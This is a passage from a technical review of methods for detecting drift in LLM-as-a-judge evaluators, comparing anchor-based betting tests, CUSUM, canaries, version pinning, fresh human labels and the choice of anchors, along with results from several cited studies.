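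Elsewhere, Li reports that the betting process detected the milder judge in all 60 HelpSteer2 runs, with a median delay of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 TL;DR runs, with a median delay of 555. The table gives 97% (58 of 60) for HelpSteer2, probably because it leaves out two alarms that came before the change.

The stricter prompt is the harder test of attribution because it can trigger the system alarm. Each dataset had 120 runs, and in half of them the product also got worse.

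| Guard window | HelpSteer2: "judge" verdicts | TL;DR: "judge" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The paper's abstract gives the last result as 240 of 240, but its results table covers only 120 runs. The prompt lowered scores more on TL;DR, so the anchors reacted sooner there, after a median of 205 items compared with 370. Every wrong verdict attributed the drift to the system. Widening the window delayed the verdict but didn't reduce the number of real system faults detected.

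With too few anchor checks, the method wrongly attributes most judge changes to the system. Li tested it on a large artificial shift with 50 anchors, a check every 20 items and a guard window of 50 items. It attributed 98 of 120 judge changes to the system on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors and a check every five items, it made this error for none of the changes on HelpSteer2 and six on TL;DR. The rate of checking probably matters more than the size of the set, because a larger set doesn't add checks. With 200 anchors in both cases, checking every 20 items instead of every five raised the median delay for the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2 from 430 to 830 items.

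The system monitor missed many real faults. When only the product got worse, the verdict was "system" in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 56 of 60 TL;DR runs. Across combinations of topic and rubric in HelpSteer2, the detection rate ranged from zero to 100%, and was close to zero for verbosity, complexity and every rubric in mathematics. A verdict of "none" is therefore weak evidence that the product is fine.

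Li estimates the cost, excluding human labels, at about 0.64 times that of judging every item with the strong judge. The cheap judge accounts for 0.125 of this, the sampled product items for 0.30 and the anchors for 0.20. A cheaper configuration costs 0.21 but misses most system faults in the hardest test. A product with heavy traffic could check anchors less often than every five items, as long as it also samples fewer product items with the strong judge, so that judge drift still shows up in the anchors first.

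### How far these results carry over

Li calls the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash a silent version bump, but an appendix describes the new judge as a smaller model. A provider's unannounced update to one model could produce a smaller shift, and detection time grows with the square of the reduction, so a shift half as large would take four times as long to detect. The stricter prompt was Li's own edit, and a team that keeps its judge prompt under version control would notice such a change without statistics.

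In the test with the milder judge, the rule never attributed the change to the system. Li acknowledges that this was partly built in, because the system monitor detects only falls in scores and a milder judge raises them. A milder judge can also hide a real decline in the product. The team's only warning would then be the anchor alarm, which wouldn't show that the product had got worse.

The streams were simulated from stored scores for the same 1,498 items in each dataset. The 60 runs therefore show how reliably the method detects one particular judge change, and they provide much less evidence than a test on 60 different changes would.

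Using stored scores also removes run-to-run noise from the simulation. An unchanged judge gives an anchor the same score each time, so the baseline is exact. A live judge's baseline would come from one noisy pass over the anchors and would differ slightly from the judge's true average. A process that runs for long enough will report that difference as drift. If run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the original scale, one pass over 200 anchors leaves a typical error of 0.0035 in the rescaled baseline. Under the earlier assumptions, the process would need on the order of 10,000 checks to report this error as drift. The system monitor ignores any fall smaller than 0.05, but the anchor process has no such margin. Scoring the anchors several times at the start would delay this false alarm, and adding a small margin to the anchor process would largely prevent it.

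A change in the judge takes longer to detect after a long stable period, because the size of the bet depends on the average of past gaps and so stays small for a while after the change. In the experiments, the change came after only 60 anchor checks. By a rough calculation with the same shift and spread, a change after 1,000 stable checks would take more than twice as long to detect as one after 60. Restarting the process at intervals would help, but each restart brings a new 10% risk of a false alarm.

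The process also tracks only averages. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 3.1 Pro, the average HelpSteer2 score for correctness moved by 0.008, yet the two judges gave different scores to 30% of the answers. Some of those differences may be noise. Still, a new judge that reorders answers without changing the average would not trigger an alarm, and a collapse like Mistral-Small 3.2's would look like mere leniency.

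Pooling the anchors also makes a change confined to one topic hard to detect. If one anchor in six belongs to the affected topic, the average shift is a sixth as large and detection takes about 36 times as many checks. Running a separate process for each topic would avoid this dilution, but each process would receive fewer checks and need a higher threshold. All the judge changes in Li's tests affected every topic.

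### Version pins, canaries and scheduled checks

Simpler precautions can prevent some drift or detect it without a betting process. The first is to request a dated model version, because the provider can redirect a general model name to new weights at any time. Sunkavalli recommends pinning the version this way where providers allow it. Pinning doesn't rule out changes in the serving system, and Zhang and Yang warn that a pinned version behind an API is not the same as frozen weights. Only a team that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can check that the weights are identical.

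A pinned version also lasts only as long as the provider keeps it available. During the essay audit, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account between the Portuguese and English essays. A team should store its judge's anchor scores while the pinned version still works, because it can't produce them after the version is withdrawn.

Canaries are a small set of fixed inputs sent to the judge at intervals. Sunkavalli used 12 essays from outside the main data, and every judge was due to mark them at temperature 0 at the start, middle and end of the study. A shift in the marks would have stopped the study. The canaries detected the loss of Sonnet 4 when all 12 calls failed, but any ordinary call would have failed too. They detected no silent change, so the study doesn't show whether 12 essays would reveal one.

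Canaries work best when the judge is fully repeatable at temperature 0, as one of Sunkavalli's judges was, because a single changed mark is then a warning. For noisier judges, the team has to compare averages. Sunkavalli compared marks from two versions of a judge and found that the differences on single essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points out of 1,000. With that much variation, a team using 12 essays would often miss a shift smaller than about 40 to 80 points.

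The 20-essay comparison that usually detected four of Sunkavalli's five version changes used a paired t-test on the marks, which gave false alarms in 4% to 6% of tests. Monitoring agreement with human marks was less efficient. For the 133-point shift between two Sonnet versions, a check on weighted kappa had a 77% chance of raising an alarm with 20 essays and a 93% chance with 50. Weighted kappa also doesn't show whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient, which the team needs to know to correct the scores.

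A single t-test works for checking a known version change. Repeating it every week at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year. A 0.1% level would make false alarms rare, but detecting the same shift would take about twice as many essays.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a classical alternative for regular checks. To watch for a stricter judge, the team updates a running total:

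new total = max(0, old total + fall in the anchor average − allowance).

Suppose the allowance is 10 points and the alarm threshold is 60. If the anchor average stays 25 points below its baseline, the total grows by 15 a week and reaches the threshold in the fourth week. The effect of a single bad week soon fades, because the total shrinks whenever the average is less than 10 points below its baseline. The threshold has to be set using data without drift, as in the similar Page–Hinkley test.

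Landesberg and Narayan list CUSUM on calibration errors as an optional diagnostic, along with a rank check that compares the judge's current order of the anchors with its original order. The rank check can reveal a change in order that leaves the average unchanged, and neither check requires extra judge calls.

### When human standards move

Frozen labels record people's opinions at the time of labelling. If users later start to expect sources in every answer, an unchanged judge will still match the old labels and trigger no alarm, even though its scores no longer reflect what users want. An anchor alarm would still mean that the judge had changed, but the change might have brought it closer to current opinion. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

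An alternative is to collect new human labels continually. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that writes short explanations of why a service recommends a title. Each week, at least three people review a sample of about 300 explanations, weighted toward newly added titles. The team measures how far the judge and each reviewer depart from the panel's consensus. If the judge falls outside the reviewers' range, the team revises the judge's rubric. A person has to approve the new rubric before it goes live, and the old one stays available.

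The judge stayed within the human range in every weekly sample during a large online trial. This is encouraging, but the trial didn't test the alarm because no real drift occurred. The standard is also easier to meet when the raters disagree, because their range is wider. If every rater labels every item, the method requires at least 900 ratings a week, whereas a frozen set only has to be labeled once.

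Fresh labels reflect current human standards, but the judge's agreement with them can fall because the judge has changed, because the product's output is now in a style that the judge handles badly, or because the raters have become stricter. Frozen and fresh labels together are therefore more informative than either alone. The table applies when the judge's average score for the product has fallen.

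| Judge's scores on frozen anchors | People's ratings of current output | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Lower | The product has got worse |
| Lower | Steady | The judge has become stricter |
| Lower | Lower | Both have changed |
| Steady | Steady | Chance, or the judge dislikes something new in the output that people don't mind |

Human ratings can also fall because the raters have become stricter. To check, the team can mix a few dozen old anchors into the raters' work without identifying them and compare the new labels with the old ones.

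### Choosing anchors

Anchors should come from the material that the judge scores in practice, because an update can spoil scores for one kind of material and not another, as the Mistral-Small update did. They also have to be typical of that material if the team wants to measure a shift accurately. The anchors in Zhang and Yang's study understated how much stricter GPT-5.5 was on the wider pool.

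Anchors with middling scores are useful because their scores can rise or fall. An answer that already gets the top mark can't score higher if the judge becomes more lenient. In HelpSteer2, coherence scores for code and mathematics average about 0.92, so anchors from those groups would be of little use for detecting growing leniency. The set also needs some clearly good and clearly bad answers, to check whether the judge still separates them.

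Using anchors whose scores cover too narrow a range can be worse than using none. Gemma 3's anchor scores were too close together to show how its scale relates to Gemma 4's. Zhang and Yang fitted a line to 24 of these anchors and got a slope of 2.5. Using this line to convert scores for other proposals made the average gap between the two versions more than ten times as large.

In pairwise benchmarks, an "anchor" is instead a fixed model whose answers the judge compares with every other model's. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. They also had five judges compare every pair of models directly, which took 866,250 comparisons, and checked how well each anchor reproduced the resulting ranking.

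The best and worst models made the poorest anchors. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts can't be used to rank the other models against each other. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with the full ranking, compared with 0.96 for the ranking based on the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

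Only prompts on which two models get different verdicts against the same anchor help to rank them. The measured share of such prompts was 45% with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure. Detecting that one model beats the other on 55% of these prompts takes 617 of them. That requires about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the anchor and 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark contains.

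Similar reasoning applies to a team that monitors a pairwise judge by rerunning it on fixed pairs of answers, though the study didn't test drift monitoring. If one answer in every pair is obviously better, the verdicts may stay the same even after the judge has become much worse at finding small differences. Closer pairs are more sensitive to this change, but their verdicts also vary more from run to run, so the team needs more pairs.

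Anchors can also leak into a judge's training data. Li's anchors come from public datasets that include the human ratings. A new judge that has learned those ratings could match them closely on the anchors while scoring fresh answers just as the old judge did. The monitor would report a judge change that doesn't affect the product's scores, and a correction fitted to the anchors would make those scores worse. Leakage could also hide a real shift in the opposite direction.

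Sunkavalli checked for leakage by giving each judge the first 150 words of an essay and measuring how closely its continuation matched the original, then comparing the overlap with that for newly written control essays. The test flagged none of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection, but Sunkavalli calls it weak because it detects only word-for-word memorization. Private anchors from the team's own product are safer than public ones.

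A team can also spoil its anchors by using them to improve the judge's prompt. The judge then fits those answers better than new ones, so its errors on them no longer represent its usual errors. Prompt development therefore needs a separate set of answers. Cached replies can also hide judge drift. Anchor calls are identical each time, so unless the team turns caching off, a service that caches replies may return the old judge's score after the judge has changed.
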